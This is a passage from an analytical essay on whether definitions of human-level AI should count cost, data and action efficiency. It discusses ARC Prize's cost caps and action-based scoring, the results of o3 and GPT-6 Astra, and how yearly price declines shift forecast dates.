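Block also replies that the limit fixes only one counterexample, and that others would need their own fixes. For example, a computer could imitate someone by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. It would solve the same equations repeatedly, so its work wouldn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but Block thought it arguably unintelligent. This example is less convincing than the table, because the calculation would reproduce everything the person's brain does. Shieber reports that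 Block later said a similar claim, about a machine that simulates a person's mental processes, went too far.

### A thousand times dearer than a worker

Even if a limit on exponential growth belongs in the definition of intelligence, it excludes only machines of astronomical size, so a machine that costs a thousand times as much as a worker could still qualify.

By Shieber's figures, conversation at an ordinary speaking rate carries about 17 bits of information per second. Making the table in Block's machine a thousand times larger adds only ten bits to the conversations it can cover, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, so the machine could last about 0.6 seconds longer. A bound that distinguishes Block's machine from a person has to deal with differences of hundreds of orders of magnitude, far more than the two or three that a price limit deals with.

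Aaronson gives a reason to treat these gaps differently. Whether a program takes a certain number of steps or twice as many depends on modeling choices and the details of the technology, but the gap between exponential and moderate growth is much less sensitive to them. A thousandfold gap in price is much larger than Aaronson's twofold gap in steps, but cheaper chips could close it in a decade if prices halved every year. They couldn't do the same for Block's table, because each halving would let it cover conversations only one bit longer.

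The size of the bill therefore matters less than how quickly it grows. Suppose the data-center clerk spends $200,000 on a one-day task, $400,000 on a two-day task and $800,000 on a four-day task. The clerk is very expensive, but its cost grows in proportion to the work, as a human clerk's does. If the same tasks cost $200,000, $2 million and $200 million, each added day would multiply the cost by ten. That would suggest that the clerk relies on brute-force search and might never manage long tasks. A definition of intelligence could use a test of this kind to include efficiency without mentioning wages.

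It would still leave out the computation needed to find the program. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for passing the test might exist, but that discovering it could take exponential computation. Running the program would then take modest computation, but training it would take more than anyone has.

### Four kinds of efficiency

In these debates, "efficiency" can refer to at least four quantities. Data efficiency is how few examples or how little experience a system needs to learn something new. Action efficiency is how few moves it needs to solve an unfamiliar environment, not counting internal computation. Computational efficiency is how few calculations it performs, and cost-efficiency is how little money it takes.

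A system can be good at one and bad at another. For example, three AI systems and a person might all finish the same unfamiliar computer game. Each unit of computation costs ten cents, and the costs in the table cover only the game, not the practice beforehand.

| Player | Practice games | Moves in the new game | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 50 | Unknown | $10 |
| Drilled AI | 3,000,000 | 50 | 1 unit | $0.10 |
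| Deliberate AI | 10 | 40 | 50,000 units | $5,000 |
| Hasty AI | 10 | 9,000 | 20 units | $2 |

The drilled AI is by far the cheapest, but it needs 300,000 times as much practice as the person. The deliberate AI needs as little practice as the person. It calculates at great length before each move, so it makes fewer moves than the person but costs 500 times as much. The hasty AI is cheap and needs little practice, but it tries moves almost at random. Requiring an AI to match the person on data would exclude only the drilled AI, on moves only the hasty one, and on money only the deliberate one.

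The amount of computation is also separate from its price. If the price of computing fell a thousandfold, the deliberate AI would cost $5 and meet a human-cost definition, although it would perform the same calculations. The price can also rise without more computation, as when a customer who chooses Fable's fast mode pays double for the same number of tokens.

Real systems show similar trade-offs. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the winner of a 2020 contest on Chollet's puzzles searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. It worked from the few examples in each puzzle, but relied on much trial and error and on knowledge its developers had built in. The 2025 winner trained a fairly small model on synthetic data, using more examples to keep the model small.

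An argument for one kind of efficiency doesn't automatically support another. Chollet argues that unlimited data can produce skill without the ability to handle anything new. If he is right, the drilled AI's success is poor evidence that it could learn a different game. That is a reason to limit practice, but not a reason to reject the deliberate AI, which learned as much from ten games as the person did. The deliberate AI might score as high as the person under Chollet's formula, despite its $5,000 bill.

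Because money buys the other resources, a price limit would make it harder for a rich developer to rely on thousands of attempts at each task, since that cost recurs every time the system does one. It would do little to limit practice, because the developer pays for millions of practice games once and can spread the cost over a billion later games. Under a price limit, the system that Chollet's argument was meant to exclude would therefore qualify, while the one that learns like a person would not.

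## ARC Prize's limits on cost and on actions

The ARC Prize Foundation limits both spending and the number of actions in its public tests of leading companies' AI systems, so the effect of each limit can be seen in practice. The foundation's test, ARC-AGI, has had three versions, all using puzzles that need no language or specialist knowledge.

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small computer games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then get through increasingly hard levels.

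### What a run may cost

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets a $10,000 cost limit on each run that tests a company's model. The foundation calculates the cost from the prices customers pay, and since 2025 it has reported a cost with every score.

The limit is much tighter in the foundation's yearly contests, where independent teams submit their own programs. The June 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed it as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or $0.42 each. A later contest page lists about $2.50 each, which would come to $300. The 2025 winner would have met either limit, since it spent $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By September 2026, the leaderboard no longer gave an amount and mentioned only "competition-specific compute constraints". The $0.42 figure is better documented. The two figures can't both be right for the same contest, so $2.50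 may reflect a larger allowance in a later one.

The foundation's reasons for limiting cost come from two families of definition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, in its September version, says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", which makes efficiency part of intelligence. Co-founder Mike Knoop made the economic argument for a human-cost definition. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026), he said that an AGI that cost $50 million per prompt to replace an hour of human labor wouldn't be economically useful. The foundation also has a practical reason, since it is a small nonprofit and says it can't afford to test every system people send it.

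None of these reasons supports the specific figure of $10,000. Because the cap applies to the whole run, a system that costs $150 per puzzle stays under it on a test of 55 puzzles but exceeds it on a test of 100. The cap also excludes training, and the foundation's rules for submitted systems set no limit on the computing or capital used to train the underlying model.

### What a person costs

The foundation paid members of the public to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in person, at a cost of $17 per puzzle. It guessed that the true limit was $2 to $5. At 300 seconds a puzzle, $17 is $204 an hour, which is high because the foundation had to pay people to travel to a testing center. A cost of $2 to $5 is $24 to $60 an hour, which is closer to ordinary pay.

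By these figures, neither limit is set at what a human costs. The $10,000 cap allows $83 for each of the 120 puzzles, about five times the measured human cost. The contest limit of $0.42 per puzzle is about a fifth of the lowest human estimate, so a machine that solved every puzzle at the same cost as a person would still break the contest's rules.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, objected on similar grounds to an earlier target of ten cents per puzzle. *o3 oh my* quotes Cotra's view that a general-purpose AI might have to be "pretty *superhuman*" to solve the puzzles at that price. The human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a person may spend minutes on a hard puzzle. If a chip of that speed rents for $2 an hour, five minutes of use costs 17 cents. A machine that used as much computation as the brain would then miss the ten-cent target but meet the $0.42 limit.

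### From $20,000 a puzzle to 67 cents

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cheaper setting and about 88% at a more expensive one. OpenAI hadn't published a price, so the foundation estimated the cost, at first putting the expensive setting in the thousands of dollars per puzzle. It later based its estimates on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which raised them about tenfold, to $200 per puzzle at the cheaper setting and $20,000 at the expensive one. The foundation took the expensive setting off its leaderboard for exceeding the $10,000 limit. Toby Ord put the expensive setting at about $30,000, while TBPN Digest still gave roughly $2,000 for the preview in March 2026.

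Costs then fell quickly. The table combines the foundation's figures for o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro with figures from *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) and ARC Prize's review of its 2025 contest. The last column shows the cost per puzzle divided by the score.

| Test and system | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | |
| o3 preview, cheaper setting (2024) | 76% | $200 | $263 |
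| o3 preview, expensive setting (2024) | 88% | $20,000 | $22,700 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (2025) | 90.5% | $11.64 | $12.86 |
| Opus 4.8, low effort (2026) | 88.0% | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Opus 4.8, max effort (2026) | 92.5% | $2.33 | $2.52 |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | |
| Contest winner (2025) | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54% | $30 | $56 |
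| Opus 4.8, low effort (2026) | 62.2% | $1.68 | $2.70 |
| Opus 4.8, high effort (2026) | 72.1% | $2.74 | $3.80 |

GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3's best score at a cost a few hundred to 2,600 times lower, depending on which estimate of o3's cost is right. Six months later, Opus 4.8 matched o3's best score for 67 cents. A conclusion drawn from o3 that AI could solve these puzzles only at very high cost would have been out of date after about a year.

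By June 2026, Opus 4.8 also met a human-cost standard on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it could solve. It cost $2.70 per solved puzzle, far below the measured human cost of $17 and within the $2 to $5 range. It did less well on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Those puzzles take people a tenth of the time, so a fair human price is a tenth of that range, or 20 to 50 cents. Opus 4.8 cost 76 cents. Its price rose only two and a half times between the two tests, while the human time rose tenfold.

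Some of the drop in price may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained heavily on puzzles like these, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct color for each number in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its color code. A model with this much practice needs less reasoning on each new puzzle, so it costs less to run. The foundation's cost figures leave out what the developer spent on training.

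### 1,024 attempts at one puzzle

Ord called o3's expensive run "preposterous". The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. That came to 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve these puzzles in about four minutes. Ord granted that the result counted for something, but said it was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

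Ord also doubted that o3 was a large advance on o1, the OpenAI model before it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay by Ord, points out that nobody had tested the two at the same cost, so the well-known chart of their scores didn't compare them like for like. After the foundation corrected its cost estimates, Ord found o3 barely above o1's trend. o3 had also trained on 75% of the test's public puzzles, which could easily explain the remaining difference. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, which broke the trend using a thousandth of the computation.

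One good reply to the complaint about 1,024 attempts is that o3 compared its own attempts and submitted an answer without being told which had succeeded. An older model such as GPT-3 could have made a trillion attempts without the right answer standing out among them. So the result showed a new ability, although an expensive one.

The other reply is that nobody knows how much computation a human brain uses on a puzzle. When a system needs far more examples than a person, critics can reasonably call its skill memorization, because people's experience is limited and roughly known. Heavy use of computation is harder to dismiss this way, because the child's four minutes might also involve an enormous amount of it.

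Rough numbers give this reply some support. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a brain does 2.4 × 10¹⁷ in four minutes. o3's 43 million words are about 57 million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation o3 needs per token, but if it were 200 billion calculations, the total would be about 1.1 × 10¹⁹, nearly fifty times the brain's. Cotra's figure could easily be wrong by that much. The cost gap is much wider and much less uncertain. At $15 an hour for a child's time, the puzzle would cost $1, compared with $20,000 or $30,000 for o3.

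Ord's objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that o3 could replace a person at these puzzles. It counts against calling o3 intelligent only if intelligence requires using little computation, and people might not meet that requirement either.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which avoids the question of how much the brain computes. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, select a cell or undo the last action, and the grid doesn't change until the player acts. Each of these inputs counts as one action, but reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count.

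For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions that the median player used, among the people who finished it. The machine's score for the level is the square of the ratio between that number and its own:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the median player needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the ratio of human to machine actions is 0.1, and the score, which is the ratio squared, is 1% instead of 10%. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% instead of 50%. The foundation squares the ratio to separate machines that play almost as efficiently as people from those that waste many moves. A machine that uses fewer actions than the person on one level can make up for a slightly worse result on another level of the same game, but ratios above 1.15 earn no extra credit, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

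Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. Suppose a machine matches the human number of actions on the first three levels, takes twice as many on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The total score is the average over all games.

In practice, the machine in the 10-against-100 example would score zero, because the foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. The cutoff is meant to limit spending, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars. It hardly affects the score, since a level that took more than five times as many actions would earn less than 4%.

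The ARC Prize Foundation describes action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computation and risk. It reflects data and risk well, because every action gives the player one more observation and one more chance to lose, but it doesn't reflect computation. A model can think for an hour before each move, or build a copy of the game in code and try thousands of plans there, without adding to the action count. A company can therefore reduce its model's action count by spending more on computation.

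The human baseline uses only players who finished a level, so a machine has to match the successful ones. The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but individual players often fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of the 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%, got through every level. On one game, only 2 of 14 players did.

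### GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Opus 4.8 reached about 1.5% in June and GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve runs on 55 unpublished games, at six effort settings and with two harnesses. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model's only record of earlier moves is whatever notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the record when it gets too long.

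| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

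Astra's best scores were 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter. The foundation also compared Astra's actions with people's in the adapter run at max effort, which scored 98.6% and was the cheapest of the twelve runs. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

More effort generally made the runs cheaper, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found on most software tasks. Effort probably saved money here because every move requires another request to the model. A model that thinks harder at the start works out the game sooner and needs fewer moves, which saves more than the extra thinking costs. Saving moves and saving money therefore went together to some extent on these games, though Astra's bill remained large.

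The harness made more difference than the effort setting. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at max effort with the standard harness. The article also objects to the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the older model didn't have the adapter. OpenAI had already argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense the record.

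It is debatable which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, and a person who had to rely on a few written notes would probably play worse too. The adapter's conditions look closer to those of the human test. Even so, anyone claiming that Astra met the action standard should add that it did so with its own company's harness.

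The foundation had expected the number of actions to still separate people from machines after machines learned to finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. If that holds for future models, counting actions will be useful mainly for detecting programs that search blindly, and counting only finished levels would rank leading models almost the same way.

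How well a model plays in the test also doesn't show how much it practiced beforehand. The foundation tries to test models that haven't prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, and it made the unpublished games different from the public ones. Astra's low number of moves is good evidence that it learned each new game quickly, but it may have practiced games in general far more than any of the human players.

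### What one game costs

The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. The foundation paid each human player $115 for a 90-minute session, in which players attempted about nine games. That comes to about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much as a person. The cheapest adapter run, at $315 per game, cost about 25 times as much as a person.

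This comparison understates the human cost because it uses the cost per attempt, and people failed far more often than Astra, which hardly ever did. If 42% of human attempts succeed, each success costs $12.78 ÷ 0.42, or about $30. Players also got a $5 bonus for each game they solved, which brings the cost per success to about $35. Astra then costs about ten times as much as a person. Elsewhere, ARC Prize gives the basic payment as about $130 per session, which would raise the human cost to $39 per success.

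The human success rate comes from the 25 public games, while Astra's cost is for the 55 unpublished ones. It isn't clear which way to adjust for this, because the foundation described the public games as easier in its April 2026 paper and as harder in its later testing policy. But no plausible adjustment would reverse the result. Human players would have to fail more than 96% of the time before a solved game cost as much as Astra's, and even on the hardest public game they failed 86% of the time.

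The session fee isn't a normal wage either. The average attempt in the foundation's study took about nine minutes, so counting failed attempts, each solved game took about 21 minutes of play on average.

| How to price the human | Cost per game | Astra's cost relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Session fee, per attempt | $12.78 | 27 times |
| Session fee and bonus, per solved game | $35 | 10 times |
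| The same with a $130 fee | $39 | 9 times |
| Playing time at $20 an hour, per solved game | $7 | 49 times |
| Playing time at $143.61 an hour, per solved game | $50 | 7 times |
| The brain's electricity, per attempt | $0.00067 | 510,000 times |

Even at $143.61 an hour, the Google engineer's pay that Kwa and colleagues used, a person is seven times cheaper than Astra.

The last row is ARC Prize's own suggestion. ARC Prize argues that most of the fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part, and that the energy their brains use is more comparable to the cost of running an AI. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents per session and 0.067 cents per game.

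But this compares the price of the brain's electricity with Astra's retail price, which also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps a profit. If electricity made up a tenth of that price, Astra would use about $34 of power per game, still about 51,000 times as much as the brain. No employer can hire a person for the price of the brain's electricity, so the figure is irrelevant to a human-cost definition. It matters to a definition that makes efficient use of energy part of intelligence, and by that standard Astra is much further from human level than its price suggests.

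Astra therefore met the standard for actions but not the one for cost on the same games. It resembles the deliberate AI in the earlier example, which made fewer moves than a person but cost 500 times as much. The foundation's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human, so whether Astra meets it depends on which kind of efficiency counts. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

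### The $10,000 rule after Astra

All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $10,000, and together they cost about $358,500. The foundation no longer enforces its $10,000 limit consistently, but the limit was still in writing in November 2026. The testing policy stated that no single run on the unpublished puzzles may cost more than $10,000, although the same document refers readers to the Astra results. The leaderboard also carried a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

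Opus 4.8 had already gone over the limit on the same 55 games in June. ARC Prize published the score anyway and announced that it would set a hard maximum for each game. Dividing $10,000 equally among the games would allow $182 for each, and even Astra's cheapest run cost $315.

The foundation removed o3's best score for breaking the cost limit but celebrated Astra's, which also broke it. Treating them differently may be justified, since Astra used fewer moves than people. The grid puzzles had no such measure, and the cost limit was the only check on brute force. But that would be a reason to replace the limit with the action standard, which the foundation hasn't done. If it had applied the written rule, Astra would have no official score on ARC-AGI-3, and the leaderboard would have omitted one of the year's largest advances in AI capabilities.

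Newer models have since repeated the result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026, but doesn't give the cost of the runs. Scores still depend heavily on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that with the standard harness GPT-6.2 Astra falls to 70.3% and Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

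On the older grid puzzles, specialized programs now also meet the money standard. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, a one-person team called Fields Model, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. The cost per solved puzzle was at most $0.46 if the contest allowed $0.42 per puzzle, or $2.74 if it allowed $2.50. Both are well below the $17 that the foundation paid people, though the higher figure is within its $2 to $5 guess at the true human limit. But contestants build these programs for this one kind of puzzle, so their low cost is weak evidence of what a general system like Astra would cost.

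## How the choice of definition moves forecast dates

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra played about as well as people or better, but an attempt cost about 27 times as much. If the same were true of all human work, AI would meet a definition of human-level that ignores cost but not yet one that requires matching human cost, and a forecaster would have to give a date for each. The time between the two dates depends on how expensive the first capable system is and how quickly the price of its work falls.

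### The delay between the two dates

Suppose the first system that can do the work costs *R* times as much as a person, and the price of that capability falls by a factor of *d* every year. After *t* years, the work costs *R* ÷ *d*ᵗ times as much as a person's. It reaches the human price when *d*ᵗ equals *R*, so:

delay in years = log *R* ÷ log *d*

If *R* is 27 and the price falls to a third every year, the ratio falls to 9, then 3, then 1 in three years. If the price falls tenfold every year, the ratio reaches 1 in 1.4 years.

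| First system's cost relative to a person | Delay at *d* = 3 | Delay at *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 27 times | 3.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 100,000 times | 10.5 years | 5.0 years |

The last row is AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine competing with a worker on $100,000 a year.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, a large error in that cost causes a much smaller error in the delay. If the first system costs 1,000 times as much as a person instead of 100 times, the delay grows by one year at *d* = 10 and by about two years at *d* = 3. A mistake about *d* matters more, since cutting it from 10 to 3 roughly doubles every delay in the table.

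The formula treats human pay and the yearly fall in price as constant. The price used must be for finished work of a fixed quality, but many published figures are prices per token.

### How quickly prices have fallen

Epoch AI used six benchmarks to estimate *d*. For each one, it took an older model's score as a threshold and tracked the lowest price per token among models that could match it. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Along the trend line through the models in between, the price fell 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

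Some of these trends rest on very little data. The trend for GPT-4o's score on the science questions covers four models released within seven months. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last. A small model that matches GPT-4 on one set of questions also may not match it at everything else, which is what a definition of human-level AI would require.

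*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, so its figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It found that, from April 2024 to October 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The fall was almost half as fast across all models.

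The rate also varied with the level of performance. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The test closest to a paid job was repairing real software faults, but Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on it to be sure that the cost had fallen at all.

Prices can fall because algorithms improve, chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. To isolate the algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about a threefold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate for the science questions, 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), and puts hardware at about 1.3-fold. Together,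 these rates reduce costs 4.2-fold a year. A system that starts at 1,000 times the human cost would then match the human cost in 4.8 years, or in three to ten years across the interval.

Part of the remaining fall comes from spending more on training. A developer can train a small model for longer, or train it on a larger model's outputs, until it performs as well as a bigger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much computation in training cuts running computation about tenfold. This shortens the delay under a definition that counts only running cost. If the definition also counts training cost, the saving is smaller and depends on how many tasks that cost is spread over.

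The newest estimate is lower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price per token fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, for models of the same capability, speed and other characteristics. It uses weekly data from the marketplace OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026.

Nearly all of that fall came from new models. The list prices of existing models stayed roughly the same. When Zhang and colleagues weighted those prices by use, they found a rise of about 11% a year, because two popular models ended their introductory offers. So the first human-level system may never become cheap. AI would reach human cost when a newer model did the same work for less, and an employer would have to switch to that model to benefit.

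Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports even slower price declines. Prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (1.6-fold). But economy models in 2026 can do far more than those in 2022, so these figures understate how quickly the price of a fixed capability falls.

The table converts the main estimates into delays.

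| Estimate | What the price is for | Yearly fall | Delay if *R* = 27 | Delay if *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest | A token, at a fixed score | 9-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's science score | A token, at a fixed score | 40-fold | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI, fastest | A token, at a fixed score | 900-fold | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test, at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 1.4 years | 4.3 to 3.0 years |
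| Algorithms and hardware only | A whole test, at a fixed score | 4.2-fold | 2.3 years | 4.8 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | A token, at a fixed capability | 3.4-fold | 2.7 years | 5.6 years |

It seems reasonable to forecast that the price of a given level of performance will fall by a factor of about 3.4 to 10 a year, with a good chance of a faster fall at first. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI both found that prices fell fastest at the highest levels of performance, where a first human-level system would be. The cost of matching o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of several hundred a year, though training on similar puzzles may explain part of that. If the price of Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games falls 3.4- to 10-fold a year from September 2026, it will reach the price of a human attempt between early 2028 and the middle of 2029.

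### What could slow the fall

Some of the cost of machine work doesn't fall with the price of tokens. Suppose a person does a task for $240, and an AI's tokens cost $2,400 for each accepted result. If the token cost falls by a factor of three each year (*d* = 3), it matches the person's $240 in 2.1 years. If someone has to spend $50 checking each accepted result, the token cost has to fall to $190, which takes 2.3 years. With $200 of checking, it has to fall to $40, which takes 3.7 years.

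Errors that the check misses also cost money. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes companies, defines the cost of an agent's action as the cost of its computation plus the expected cost of getting it wrong. A 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake adds $100 to the cost of a task, even if the tokens are free. Only a more reliable agent, or one whose mistakes do less damage, can reduce this expected cost.

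The cost of a task can also fall more slowly than the price of tokens. If tokens become 40 times cheaper in a year, but the cheaper model needs ten times as many, the task becomes only four times cheaper. At that yearly rate, a system that starts at 1,000 times the human cost would take five years to reach human cost, instead of 1.9.

When AI gets cheaper, customers often spend the savings on more computation or better models. *The Headless Firm* argues that cheaper tokens increase the demand for longer reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token fell only 17% a year, while the price of a fixed capability fell 71%. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed level or rose, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. Older capabilities still get cheaper, but each new one tends to be expensive when it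 arrives, so a forecaster can't assume that cheap tokens will make the first human-level system cheap.

In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), St. Amant, who works at Microsoft, expects the price per token for a given level of intelligence to keep falling, though a shortage of resources such as chips may eventually stop the decline. St. Amant adds that reasoning models and long agent tasks occupy hardware for longer.

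*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes how such a floor could form. A provider that has already paid for its chips only has to cover electricity and operations, so it can sell tokens cheaply for as long as the chips last. A newcomer that has to buy chips when memory is expensive can't match that price. The established provider then has little reason to charge less, and the price settles near its running costs.

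That floor applies to ordinary models. *Memory Scarcity* treats the most capable models as a separate premium tier, where providers can charge more because customers have no good substitute. A company with the only human-level system could price it just below a worker's salary, even if it cost much less to run. The system would then only narrowly meet a human-cost definition.

### When there is no delay

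If the first capable system is already cheaper than a person, *R* is below 1 and the formula gives a negative number. With *R* = 0.1 and *d* = 10, the result is minus one year. The human-cost milestone can't arrive before the capability exists, so a negative result means the two milestones arrive together.

Including cost-efficiency in the definition may not change the forecast date. Most successful AI runs on METR's tasks cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would, and if the last tasks AI learns to do are also this cheap, the cost requirement will cause no delay. Jurkovic, however, guessed that the first systems with a superhuman coder's abilities would be ten to a hundred times too expensive. If costs fall 3.4- to 10-fold a year, that gives a delay of one to about four years.

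A developer's willingness to spend can create a delay between the any-cost date and the human-cost date. If a lab uses long reasoning and many attempts to reach human-level performance two years earlier at enormous cost, the any-cost date becomes two years earlier, but the human-cost date may not change. The delay would then be longer even though the affordable system arrives no later. If the lab never spent more than a person's wage on a task, there would be no delay.

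Cheaper computing, on the other hand, can bring forward the dates of both the first capable system and the first affordable one. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been if any one of five inputs had been halved. The researchers thought halving the fall in computing costs would have had the largest effect. A forecaster who expects computing prices to stop falling should therefore push both dates back.

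AI could also shorten the delay by speeding up AI research. In an interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil described a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI without needing more chips and perhaps fit ten years of progress into six months, twenty times the normal pace. Better algorithms alone would normally take 5.9 years to close a 1,000-fold cost gap, at 3.22-fold a year. At twenty times the pace, they would take about three and a half months, so the choice between the two meanings of human-level AI would hardly affect the date. Erdil gives this scenario only a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

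AI could replace many workers before it is human-level at any cost if customers accept lower quality, such as cheap haircuts that are slightly uneven. That would be a different milestone from human-level AI. If a human-cost definition and an any-cost definition require the same quality, AI cannot meet the human-cost one first.

### Surveys with and without the cost clause

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues, has two milestones for human-level AI, and both include the cost clause. In autumn 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching HLMI, the milestone about tasks, by 2047, and FAOL, the one about jobs, by 2116. Since both milestones include the clause, the 69-year gap between them can't be used to measure how the clause affects forecast dates.

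These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. Three years later, AI was settling conjectures that had been open for decades. The forecasts had already been changing quickly. In the one year since the previous survey, the date for HLMI had moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for FAOL from 2164 to 2116.

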